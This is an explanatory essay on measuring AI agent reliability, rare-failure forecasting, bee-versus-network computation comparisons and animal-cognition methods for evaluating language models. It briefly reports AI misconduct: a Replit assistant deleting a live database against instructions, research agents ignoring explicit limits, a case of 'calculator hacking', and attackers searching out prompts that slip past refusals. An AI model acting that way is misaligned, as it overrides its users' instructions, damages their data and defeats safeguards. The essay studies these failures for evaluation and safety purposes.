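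Hidden mistakes could be harder to correct for. TechRadar mentions that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a lot of effort to fix. If a task looks finished and no one has complained, a classifier may record a success before anyone discovers the error.

The data also allow a rough check of Ord's original model. Under a constant risk of failure, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would imply about 21% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, and the 23% rate from March would imply 5%. The reported rates were 35% and 13%. With s = 0.6, the predictions are 31% and 11%, which are much closer. This isn't a clean test, because researchers may have delegated only those long tasks that they thought suitable for an agent, but the result is consistent with Hamilton's analysis.

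### Do these data undercut the benchmark trends?

Naam calculates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts that convert capability-index scores into METR-style horizons give roughly 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

He blames benchmarks' bias towards tasks that a computer can check, which are tidier than real work. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. If that continues, the error in a forecast that AI will soon do months of research unaided will grow each year.

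Other evidence supports him on messy work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computation and six days. The original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents ignored explicit length limits and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Failing to follow plain instructions is a problem of reliability as much as of research ability. There were only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers.

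METR accepts part of Naam's point. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) says that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude and are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. METR also says that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might in a year or two, so its suite isn't a random sample of the tasks in anyone's job.

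The best reply to Naam is that the gap may be large without growing. If horizons double every four months on real work as well as on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of about 20 months. Some of the gap may also exist because METR used general programmers' times instead of specialists'. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, METR's original paper found similar rates of improvement on messy and tidy tasks, although messiness hurt AI systems more than people.

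Whether the gap is growing depends on the chosen success rate. If OpenAI's two groups of tasks had typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, METR's logistic formula gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, only a little slower than the benchmark trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. These are crude estimates from two numbers per month, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. But they show how Naam can be right about slow progress at 80% while agents improve rapidly at the tasks they complete about half the time.

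An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length, such as those caused by an ambiguous request or a broken tool. An agent with a half-life of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours under Ord's original formula. If 15% of requests fail whatever their length, its 80% horizon drops to 52 minutes, and if 19% do, it drops to 11 minutes. Even then, its 50% horizon drops only to about 7 hours. Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure for such failures and says his overall conclusions hold under different adjustments, but the exact value of 16 minutes still deserves little confidence.

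Naam's argument is therefore strong against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can delegate without checking the result. It is weaker against the claim that AI is speeding up research, since researchers can check an agent's work and discard failures. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI) reports METR's estimate of a recent speed-up at Anthropic of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, most of which METR attributes to AI. But that estimate comes from benchmark scores, so it can't settle a dispute about whether benchmarks reflect real work, and Naam cites economists who think that higher spending explains much of the speed-up. The tasks an agent completes half the time or less matter more for judging danger than the 80% horizon does, and agents are improving fast on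 those tasks in OpenAI's data.

### More than a success rate

Two agents with the same success rate can differ in how much harm they do when they fail. One might leave a form half finished, and the other might delete a customer's files. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) starts from harmful failures, such as when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

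They took four aspects of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and devised twelve measures for them:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still works when a tool fails, a date format changes or a user words the same request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success, so that tasks it is 80% sure about succeed 80% of the time.
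- Safety, in a narrow sense, is how often it breaks rules such as a ban on destructive actions, and how severe the consequences are.

An agent's consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the fraction of runs in which it succeeds at a given task. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.8², or 0.64. An agent that always succeeds at 90% of the tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, although its overall success rate is the same. To measure robustness, the testers divide the success rate with a disturbance by the success rate without it. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% when its tools sometimes fail scores 0.75.

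The safety score is one minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of the violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get an excellent average.

Researchers tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. Success rates rose considerably in that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The leading companies' models were similarly reliable, so buyers could not get a much more reliable system by changing supplier. Consistency and predictability needed the most work.

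The paper appeared before models such as GPT-6 Astra, and its scoring may make progress look slower than it is. A model that goes from never solving a hard task to solving it half the time is more capable, but its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0. Because scores stop at 1, improvements near the top also look small. Raising a task's success rate from 99% to 99.9% eliminates nine in ten failures but raises the consistency score only from 0.96 to just under 1. Weighting the three aspects equally is also a choice, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend looking at the individual measures that matter for a particular use, which is more informative than the total.

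### Failures too rare to see

For some failures, even 99.9% reliability is far too low. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A tester who has never seen a failure of some kind can still work out how common it might be. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

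(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n test runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the tester can say only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If people use the system a million times a day, up to about 1,000 failures a day would be consistent with that result.

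The true failure rate may be much lower, or zero. But if it were 1 in 10,000, 3,000 test runs would have a 74% chance of showing no failures, and the system would then fail about 100 times a day in use. Lowering the upper limit to one failure a day would take three million runs without a failure, and a person or an automated system would have to check every run.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined this problem for software in aircraft and other critical systems. Testing alone can't show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. They calculated that if the only evidence is that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Evidence from good development practice or from independently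 written backup programs helps, but they argued that it isn't enough to establish such a low failure rate. The problem is harder for neural networks, because engineers can't inspect their rules as they can with ordinary software.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a small test by measuring how close each run came to failing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible output. A tester can therefore calculate the chance that a given prompt produces a particular harmful text, even if the text never appears. Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest chances, and Jones and colleagues found that these rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. If p(n) is the chance of harmful output for the most dangerous prompt in a typical set of n, then:

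−ln(−ln p(n)) ≈ a + b ln n

The tester finds a and b from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and extends the line to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the harmful text, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The formula forecasts a chance of about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no harmful text.

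Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using two Claude models, both before and after their final training. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolates from all the prompts instead of the most dangerous ones. An underestimate can lead a developer to release a model that needs more safeguards.

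A factor of ten can still be the difference between one harmful answer a week and one or two a day. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the worst in a small test. Most of the experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one specific text or keyword, but a model can give the same dangerous advice in many ways.

### Attackers and changed conditions

The rule of three and the method of Jones and colleagues both assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts in use, but attackers don't choose prompts at random. Suppose one ordinary request in 100 million gets past a model's refusals. At a million uses a day, this would happen about once every 100 days, and no random test of practical size would find it. But an attacker who searches for such a prompt can find it and post it online, where thousands of people could use it the same afternoon.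 After that, the original estimate would still be correct for ordinary requests but would barely help predict how often the refusals fail overall.

The formula for the chance of at least one success in k attempts assumes that every attempt is equally likely to work. But an attacker who adapts learns from each refusal, so the hundredth attempt may be far more likely to work than the first. In that case, the formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success. Jones and colleagues therefore limit their claims about misuse to attackers who do not adapt. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their definition of reliability.

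Ordinary changes cause a similar problem without any attacker. A new version of the model, a new tool or a new group of customers can raise the failure rate, and earlier runs provide little evidence of how often the system will fail under the new conditions. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was about 20 times too low partly because its simulated environment differed from the real one.

Failures may also happen together. Thousands of copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so if a popular website changes its layout, all of them may fail within the same hour. An average of one failure a day could mean 365 failures in one afternoon and none during the rest of the year, which is much harder for a company to deal with than one each day. No number of runs in an unchanging test environment would reveal this risk, so testers have to change the conditions deliberately. To estimate the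 risk from attackers, they have to hire skilled people to attack the system and record how long it takes them to succeed.

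## Can an AI system be compared with an insect?

Failure rates and time horizons are hard to picture, so people sometimes describe an AI system as about as clever as a particular animal. Insects are a natural choice because their brains are small and biologists have studied them closely. A honeybee's brain has about a million neurons, the cells that carry signals, and about a billion synapses, the connections between them. Biologists have a connectome for the fruit fly, which is a map of its neurons and their connections. Insects can do more than their size suggests. Bees have learned to recognise photographs of human faces and to tell paintings by Monet from those by Picasso.

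### Animal brains in a forecast of AI

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast when people might develop transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method, biological anchors, assumes that running such a system will take roughly as much computation as the human brain uses. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Cotra's central estimate was 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

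No transformative system existed on which to test the assumption, so Cotra compared computer vision models with bees. She argued that the models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor investigated this claim in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?* (2021) as an intern at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked.

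Shor needed a task that both bees and neural networks had attempted. She chose few-shot image classification, sorting new pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. The task has some relevance to Cotra's forecast, because a system that learns new tasks quickly could have a large effect on the world, but Shor admits that she chose it mainly for practical reasons.

The choice of task matters because some tasks give absurd results. By Shor's figures, a human brain runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and takes a couple of seconds to add two six-digit numbers, which a computer does with one operation. The computer is therefore quadrillions of times more efficient at addition, but this ratio is no help in estimating how much computation an AI system would need to do a person's job.

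### Honeybees in a maze

Shor based the bees' side of the comparison on an experiment in *Grouping of visual objects by honeybees* (Zhang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2004). The experiment used pictures of star-shaped flowers, circular flowers, plant stems and landscapes.

A bee entered a maze and saw a sample picture on the wall. It flew through a hole in that wall into a second chamber, where it could look through a transparent wall at four pictures on the far side of a third chamber. Each picture had a tube beside it, and only the tube beside the picture that matched the sample led to sugar water. The researchers counted the first tube the bee landed on as its choice, so a bee guessing at random would be right 25% of the time.

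For three days, the researchers rewarded bees for finding the picture identical to the sample. Each bee collected about 80 rewards. They kept moving the correct picture so that the bees couldn't memorise its position. In a control where all four pictures matched the sample, the bees could no longer find the sugar, which showed that they weren't smelling it.

The researchers then used new pictures for the four choices. The correct one now belonged to the same category as the sample but was not identical to it. The bees had never had to do this before, but they chose correctly about 60% of the time.

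The bees had also scored about 60% at finding an identical picture, which should be much easier. Shor suspects that poor eyesight held down both scores. She estimates that the bees saw each picture at only about 20 by 20 pixels. If so, the 60% reflects the design of the maze as well as the bees' ability to form categories.

The bees may also have learned during the test, because the researchers kept rewarding correct choices to stop them from giving up. Each bee made about 28 visits in this part of the experiment. To limit learning, they tested each bee for only two visits at a time and returned it to the original training in between.

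### The network's score

Shor compared the bees with an image classifier from 2019. Its developers had tested it on CIFAR-FS, a collection of small pictures (32 by 32 pixels) in a hundred categories. The network saw one example from each of five categories and then had to place a new picture in one of them. It was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Choosing among five categories is harder than choosing among four. Shor estimated that the bees' 60% was equivalent to about 55% on a five-way task. A simpler method is to calculate how far each score is along the range from chance to a perfect score. The bees got (60 − 25)/75, or 47% of the way, and the network got (72.8 − 20)/80, or 66%.

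The network did better on both calculations, but its pictures were probably easier, because two of the bees' four categories were flowers that looked very alike. Shor therefore treats the two performances as roughly comparable. She had picked the least accurate network on a public list, where accuracy ran from about 70% to 90%, because it was the closest to the bees.

### Counting the computation

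Shor had no published figure for the cost of running this network, so she scaled down the cost of a similar one. A network with 18 layers needs about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP for a picture of 112 by 112 pixels. The network in the comparison has 12 layers and uses pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. If the cost is proportional to the number of layers and the number of pixels:

5 × 10⁸ × (12/18) × (32/112)² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture

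Shor's post has 122 where it should have 112, and she rounds the result to 2 × 10⁷. The difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty about the bee.

A bee's brain doesn't do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so its FLOP/s needs a definition. Shor adopts one from a 2020 report on the human brain by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy: the computation a computer would need to simulate the brain closely enough to reproduce what it can do. Most of this goes on passing signals across synapses and working out when each neuron fires. Using Carlsmith's central values for human neurons, Shor gets:

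synapses: 10⁹ × 0.3 signals per second × 10 FLOP per signal = 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s

neurons: 10⁶ × 10⁴ FLOP/s each = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

The total is 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Shor counts only the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that are important for learning and contain about a third of the bee's neurons. This leaves about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. She assumes that a bee takes five seconds to choose a picture, so one choice costs:

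4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s × 5 s = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

This is a thousand times as much as the network uses.

### How firm is the factor of a thousand?

Almost every number for the bee is a guess. The five-second figure comes from a remark that a ten-minute test involved about two visits per bee. With about ten bees, each visit took at most 30 seconds, and Shor cut this "somewhat arbitrarily" to five seconds to allow for flying time and pauses between visits. If a bee decides in half a second, the gap falls from a thousandfold to a hundredfold.

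The values for neurons are even less certain. Carlsmith gives ranges of 0.1 to 1 signal per second at each synapse, 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, and 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each neuron's firing. A bee's choice takes about 17 times as much computation as the network's if all three values are at the bottom of their ranges, and about 90,000 times as much if they are all at the top. Both extremes are unlikely, and the true values for bees could also fall outside these ranges, because Carlsmith was writing about people.

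It is also unclear how much of the brain to count. Carlsmith guessed that people use between 0.3% and 10% of their visual cortex to classify images. Shor applies this guess to bees and concludes that even the lowest estimate leaves them about ten times less efficient than the network. That is the result if 0.3% of the whole brain is at work:

0.003 × 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 5 s ≈ 2 × 10⁸ FLOP

If the 0.3% applies only to the mushroom bodies, the gap is about threefold. So the same experiment is compatible with the bee being a thousand times less efficient than the network or nearly as efficient.

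A deeper problem is that simulating a machine can take much more computation than doing its job. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, for example, takes far more computation than adding two numbers. Simulating a bee brain may be equally wasteful, in which case Shor's figure overstates the computation the task requires. The figure could also be too low. One commenter on her post cited a study in which researchers needed a neural network of five to eight layers to imitate a single neuron from the cortex.

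### Was it a fair contest?

Shor writes that her comparison is biased against bees. The network's developers built it for this kind of classification, but bees evolved to do other things. The experimenters had trained the bees only to find identical pictures. A bee's brain also has to control flight, find the way home and recognise other bees. Shor did not know how to allow for this, and she thinks it is probably the largest bias in the comparison.

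Bees also seem to need far fewer examples than networks do, but this is hard to judge. The bees saw only one picture from each category in training, but they saw it repeatedly over three days. Shor guesses that they needed the repetition to understand what the experimenters wanted, not to learn the categories. The network had practised on many other categories before the test. Bees may also have inherited useful knowledge about flowers from millions of years of evolution, and no experimenter can remove that knowledge.

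Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised similar objections in a comment on Shor's post and added that the bees may have recognised the right picture but sometimes flown elsewhere because they wanted to do something else. If a bee could recognise the right picture 90% of the time, it would have to choose at random on about 46% of its visits to score only 60%. That seems a lot for an animal that is there to collect sugar, but even fewer random choices could have lowered the score.

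Another commenter objected that Shor counted only the computation needed to classify a picture. Training uses most of a network's computation, so including it would narrow the gap. But the comparison would then also have to include the bee's training, which could mean either its own lifetime or the evolution of its species, and nobody has a good way to choose between them.

### What the comparison does for the forecast

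Shor's result suggests that AI may need a thousand times less computation than a brain. When she put this into Cotra's model and left everything else the same, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. She was very unsure of the result, so she advised moving the date only to about 2045.

Shah thought the factor of a thousand should be about 50 times smaller, so that a transformative system would need a twentieth as much computation as the human brain. He reasoned that such a system would have to be much more general than an image classifier, though perhaps less general than a person. He called this a wild guess, and it also led him to a date of about 2045.

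Shor argues that her result still supports Cotra's method somewhat, because a much larger gap would have made any extrapolation from animals to AI suspect. This is fair, but the support is weak because her estimate could have been dozens of times lower or higher without contradicting what biologists know about neurons, so very few outcomes would have counted against the method. The comparison also concerns only one of the forecast's assumptions. Another commenter pointed out that enough computation doesn't help until someone discovers the right algorithm.

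### Movement does part of the work

Shor's calculation may be wrong to treat seeing as something a bee does with its brain alone. HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues (2025) show why in *A neuromorphic model of active vision*. They built a computer model of the parts of a bee's brain that handle vision and learning, and trained it to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign.

The model has a simulated eye with 5,625 light receptors. It receives the sign as five overlapping patches in quick succession, as a bee would when flying past. Signals from the earlier patches take longer to travel through the network, so all five arrive together at neurons that respond to edges moving in particular directions. A single output neuron then indicates which sign the simulated bee prefers.

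MaBouDi and colleagues trained 20 simulated bees and changed how they moved. Guessing would give 50%.

| How the simulated bee looked at the sign | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Scanned the lower left corner at normal speed | at least 98% |
| Scanned the lower half at normal speed | at least 96% |
| Scanned at three times the normal speed | 70% |
| Scanned the whole sign at normal speed | 60–63% |
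| Did not move | 60% |

The simulated brain had the same design in every row. The simulated bees performed almost perfectly when they flew close to the sign and looked at one part of it, but did little better than guessing when they didn't. From more than 100 mm away, they could not tell the signs apart. Real bumblebees also inspect the lower half of such patterns, and from a distance they choose at random and then fly closer to look.

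This is another reason to doubt that bees can do no better than the 60% they scored in the maze. They probably chose from the second chamber, too far from the pictures to scan them closely. The same bees might have scored much higher if they could have flown up to each picture before choosing.

A bee's body therefore affects its score much as the harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* quotes MaBouDi's view that intelligence comes from brains, bodies and the environment working together. In the same article, his co-author Lars Chittka says it makes no sense to speculate about brain size and intelligence without knowing the computations behind a given task.

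The model is a simplification, and some descriptions overstate what it can do. MaBouDi and colleagues found that simulated bees could still distinguish signs and faces when only 36 neurons passed visual information to the learning centre. But thousands of other simulated cells had already processed the image, so the result does not show that 36 neurons can recognise a face on their own. Real bees can also remember how differently angled bars are arranged in the four quarters of a pattern, a task the model failed.

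Movement can even change what kind of task a bee is doing. In one experiment, bees had to choose a pattern in which any shape appeared above a particular reference shape, such as a cross. Psychologists generally regard this as a test of spatial concepts when they give it to primates. Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018), in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, filmed bees doing it and found that they flew in a fixed way and inspected the shapes one at a time. A bee that inspects the bottom shape first only has to recognise the cross, and needs no concept of "above", because the cross is at the bottom of every correct pattern.

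### How to test an animal fairly

Researchers who study animal minds have been finding explanations like this one for more than a century. Their most famous case is Clever Hans, a horse who toured Germany in the early 20th century and correctly answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. Psychologists discovered that he could not do arithmetic and was responding to tiny movements that his owner made without realising it.

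Researchers guard against such mistakes with Morgan's canon, a rule named after the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. Under this rule, they should not credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one can explain what it did. For example, they should not conclude that a bee understands "above" if recognising a cross is enough to explain its behaviour.

The canon is only a guide to which explanation to prefer when the evidence fits both. Researchers add controls to find out which one is true. *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which chimpanzees saw a picture and then had to pick the matching one from several choices. They were right more than 90% of the time, but further tests showed that they had memorised 17 separate rules about which picture to choose in which situation instead of learning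 to match.

One remedy for memorisation is to use more pictures than the animal can memorise. Rane and colleagues cite an experiment in which pigeons memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures but learned a general rule when there were up to 768. Another remedy is to test the animal on completely different material. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* describes bees that learned to match colours and then successfully matched black-and-white stripes they had never seen in training, which memorised rules about colours would not explain.

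Fair tests also have to separate performance from competence. A fish that can't ride a bicycle may still be good at navigation, and an animal may fail a memory test because it isn't hungry or is afraid of the equipment.

### Do bees count?

The dispute over whether bees can count shows how hard it is to rule out simpler explanations. The biologist Elmer Leppik published one of the first studies in 1953. According to *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects* (2013), he found that bees could tell apart flowers with one, two and three petals, but he used no controls or statistical tests. A flower with three petals usually has more colour and more edge than a flower with one, so Leppik's bees may have told them apart without counting.

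Removing these clues is hard because removing one can create another. Rane and colleagues describe how researchers tested whether macaque monkeys could use number by showing them groups of shapes. If all the shapes are the same size, a larger group covers more of the picture. If the researchers keep the total area constant, the shapes in a larger group have to be smaller, and the monkeys could go by the size of the shapes instead. The researchers eventually used seven sets of pictures, each designed to rule out a different way of succeeding without using number.

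Later experimenters reported that honeybees can keep track of up to four landmarks on a flight. MaBouDi and colleagues cite evidence that bumblebees look at the items in a pattern one after another, which at least resembles counting. Sceptics can reply that a bee might instead respond to how long it scans or how many edges it passes.

Part of this dispute is about what "counting" means, and reporting only that "bees can count" hides that disagreement. If counting means responding to number when size, area and edge length can't serve as cues, well-controlled experiments can settle the question. Under a stricter meaning, bees would have to pass much broader tests to show that they have an idea of "three" that applies equally to petals, landmarks and sounds.

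### The same rules for language models

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, recommends borrowing methods from research on children and animals. Rane and colleagues turn such methods into five principles. Evaluators should:

- design controls as if they were trying to prove themselves wrong;
- vary the material;
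- study the pattern of failures;
- keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about what causes it;
- give each subject a fair chance to show what it can do.

They applied these principles to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and to transitive inference. This is the ability to work out that if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, then A is bigger than C. Researchers have studied it in rats, pigeons, monkeys and wasps.

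The easiest tests used the letters or a list of animals in order of size. Rane and colleagues then replaced the animal names with random strings of characters, or put the animals in the wrong order, so the model had to answer as if a small animal were bigger than a large one. They also replaced "bigger than" with the symbol ">".

Their last test came from animal laboratories and did not mention size or order. The model had to choose between two words, and the researchers told it whether it was right. The seven words had a hidden order, and the model practised only on neighbouring pairs, for 60 trials in all. It learned each pair within three to five trials. The researchers then tested it on words it had never seen together.

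| Test | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three or four letters in order | 100% |
| Animals in order of size | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in the wrong order | 78% |
| Hidden order, learned by trial and error | 40% |

Guessing would give 50% on the last test, so the model did no better than chance. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o does not have a general ability for transitive inference, but a tester who had used only the first test would have concluded that it does.

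Their broader point is convincing, but their conclusion about GPT-4o is less certain. In the last test, the model had to notice that the words had an order before it could reason about it, so it might have failed at noticing rather than at reasoning. Giving it a hint, or letting it write out its reasoning, would help show which step failed. They also tested only one model, which is now well behind the best.

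It is also unclear what a pass would have shown. Allen (2006) describes a long argument about whether animals that pass such tests are reasoning or have only formed associations. In the usual five-item version, A is always the right choice and E never is. B might gain some appeal from appearing next to A, and D might lose some from appearing next to E. An animal would then prefer B to D without inferring anything. Allen notes that it is unclear whether such explanations would work for ranks in a monkey troop, which can have scores of members.

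GPT-4o's errors in the tests with lists also resembled those of animals. Like people, pigeons and macaques, it did better when the two items in a pair were far apart in the order than when they were close together. This similarity doesn't show that the causes are the same.

For some questions, the cause of a behaviour doesn't matter. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to their young and do so less as the pups grow up. Biologists call this "functional" teaching, which describes the behaviour without claiming that the adults know what their pups don't know. Similarly, a developer worried about weapons needs to know whether a model can give correct instructions. A model that does so by association is just as dangerous as one that reasons. Morgan's canon is a good rule for deciding what to say about a model's mind, but it doesn't justify dismissing a dangerous result. The cause does matter for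 predicting whether the model will succeed on a new problem.

### Putting AI systems through animal tests

Some researchers have borrowed the experiments as well as the rules. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated three-dimensional world in which an AI agent looks for food among walls, ramps and other obstacles. Its designers wanted to test whether agents that were superhuman at particular games could handle tasks they had not trained on. A later paper with the same main title (2023) presented a new version as a "virtual laboratory" for both psychologists and AI researchers.

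The designers held a competition with tests in ten categories of animal cognition. According to *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), even the best agents did significantly worse than a human child in every category except food retrieval, internal modelling and numerosity. These agents were built well before today's large language models, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) put language models into the same world without special training. The models produced meaningful results, but steering may have been so difficult for them that it affected their scores on some tasks more than their thinking did.

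*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) removes most of the steering problem by turning nine classic experiments on rats and mice into text maps. In one, the model has to collect food from four arms of an eight-armed maze without wasting visits. The model isn't told the goal and has to work it out from rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time on average, compared with about 78.9% for rodents and 38% for an agent that moved at random.

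The models' apparent advantage over rats rests on two numbers that come from very different procedures. Bugaud estimated the rodents' scores from published learning curves and describes them as rough reference points. The animals had several training sessions, while the models had none. The rodents also had to move through real mazes, whereas the models were given a map. In the water maze, a rat has to find a hidden platform, but the models' map marks the platform with a symbol.

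The scoring helped the models too. Each experiment came in three views, and Bugaud counted only the one on which each model scored best. Using a single view for all experiments lowers the scores by about 5 to 15 percentage points. That would put Claude Opus 4.7 between about 72% and 82%, so it may not beat the rodents' average.

A smaller model scored between 20% and 57% depending only on its set-up, including how many moves it had to plan at a time and how much of its history it could see. Bugaud therefore says his benchmark measures the model and its interface together.

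The systems' abilities are also very uneven, which the average doesn't show. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the eight-armed maze every time, but most of the leading models succeeded only 10% to 40% of the time at the shuttle box, where an animal learns to move away when a signal warns of a shock. A very simple learning program got 100% on the shuttle box and 0% on every maze, so whether it is "smarter" than a leading language model depends on the test.

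Matching test conditions is difficult even without AI. Goto (2025) points out in *Beyond Anthropomorphism by Design* that studies comparing people with other animals still often don't test the people under the same constraints as the animals.

### Which comparisons mean something?

A comparison between an AI system and an animal can be informative if it concerns one task and states the conditions: what each side could see, how much practice it had, how it could move or respond, and what counted as success. For example, honeybees chose the right one of four categories 60% of the time, from a distance, after about 80 rewards for matching identical pictures. A researcher could give a network the same pictures at the same resolution and the same kind of practice, then meaningfully compare its score with the bees' score.

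A comparison of efficiency also depends on how much of the brain we count and how we convert its activity into arithmetic. Shor's calculation is useful for showing how much each of these choices matters, but her factor of a thousand is much too uncertain to treat as a property of bees or networks.

Calling an AI system "as smart as a bee" has no clear meaning, because no test could show whether it is true. The network in Shor's comparison sorts small pictures better than a bee does, but it can't fly to a flower, remember where the hive is or learn a new kind of task in three days. There is no correct way to combine these abilities into a single score. A similar amount of computation doesn't make the phrase meaningful either, since the same simulated bee brain scored from 60% to 98% depending on how it moved.

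Describing an AI system as "less intelligent than an insect" is particularly unhelpful for choosing safeguards, because people may assume that the system is harmless. A program that can't find its way out of a simple maze may still be able to find a weakness in a bank's software.

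## Why does access to every part of a network not explain what it can do?

Shor had to guess how much computation a bee's brain does, partly because nobody can record all of its million neurons at once. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers with full access to an artificial network can record every weight and every activation (a number the network computes while processing an input). They can also change any of these numbers and run the network again. But nobody can tell from these numbers whether the network can design a poison.

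Simon and colleagues argue that networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because they are hidden. A computer can calculate the output for any one input from the network's weights. But an ability is a pattern across a huge range of inputs. If a model processes text as fragments from a list of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 fragments, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can try them all, so researchers need a shorter description of what the network computes.

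Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such descriptions inside the network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

### More features than neurons

A natural first step is to examine single neurons, the network's basic units, but this only sometimes works. In the 2010s, researchers found neurons in language networks that tracked quotation marks or brackets. But most neurons in a large language model respond to several unrelated things, so no single label fits them.

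The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many neurons. A feature is something the network represents, such as "Texas" or "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gives a reason to expect this: language models contain information about people who are only slightly famous, and there are presumably more such people than neurons.

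A network with only two neurons can represent three features like this:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Multiplying each neuron's activity by its number in a feature's row and adding the two results shows how strongly that feature is present. A negative total counts as zero.

- If only Texas is present, the neurons are at (1, 0). The readings are 1 for Texas and −0.5 for the other two, so only Texas registers.
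- If Texas and rhyme are both present, their patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right two features register, but at half strength.
- If all three are present, the patterns cancel to (0, 0) and nothing registers.

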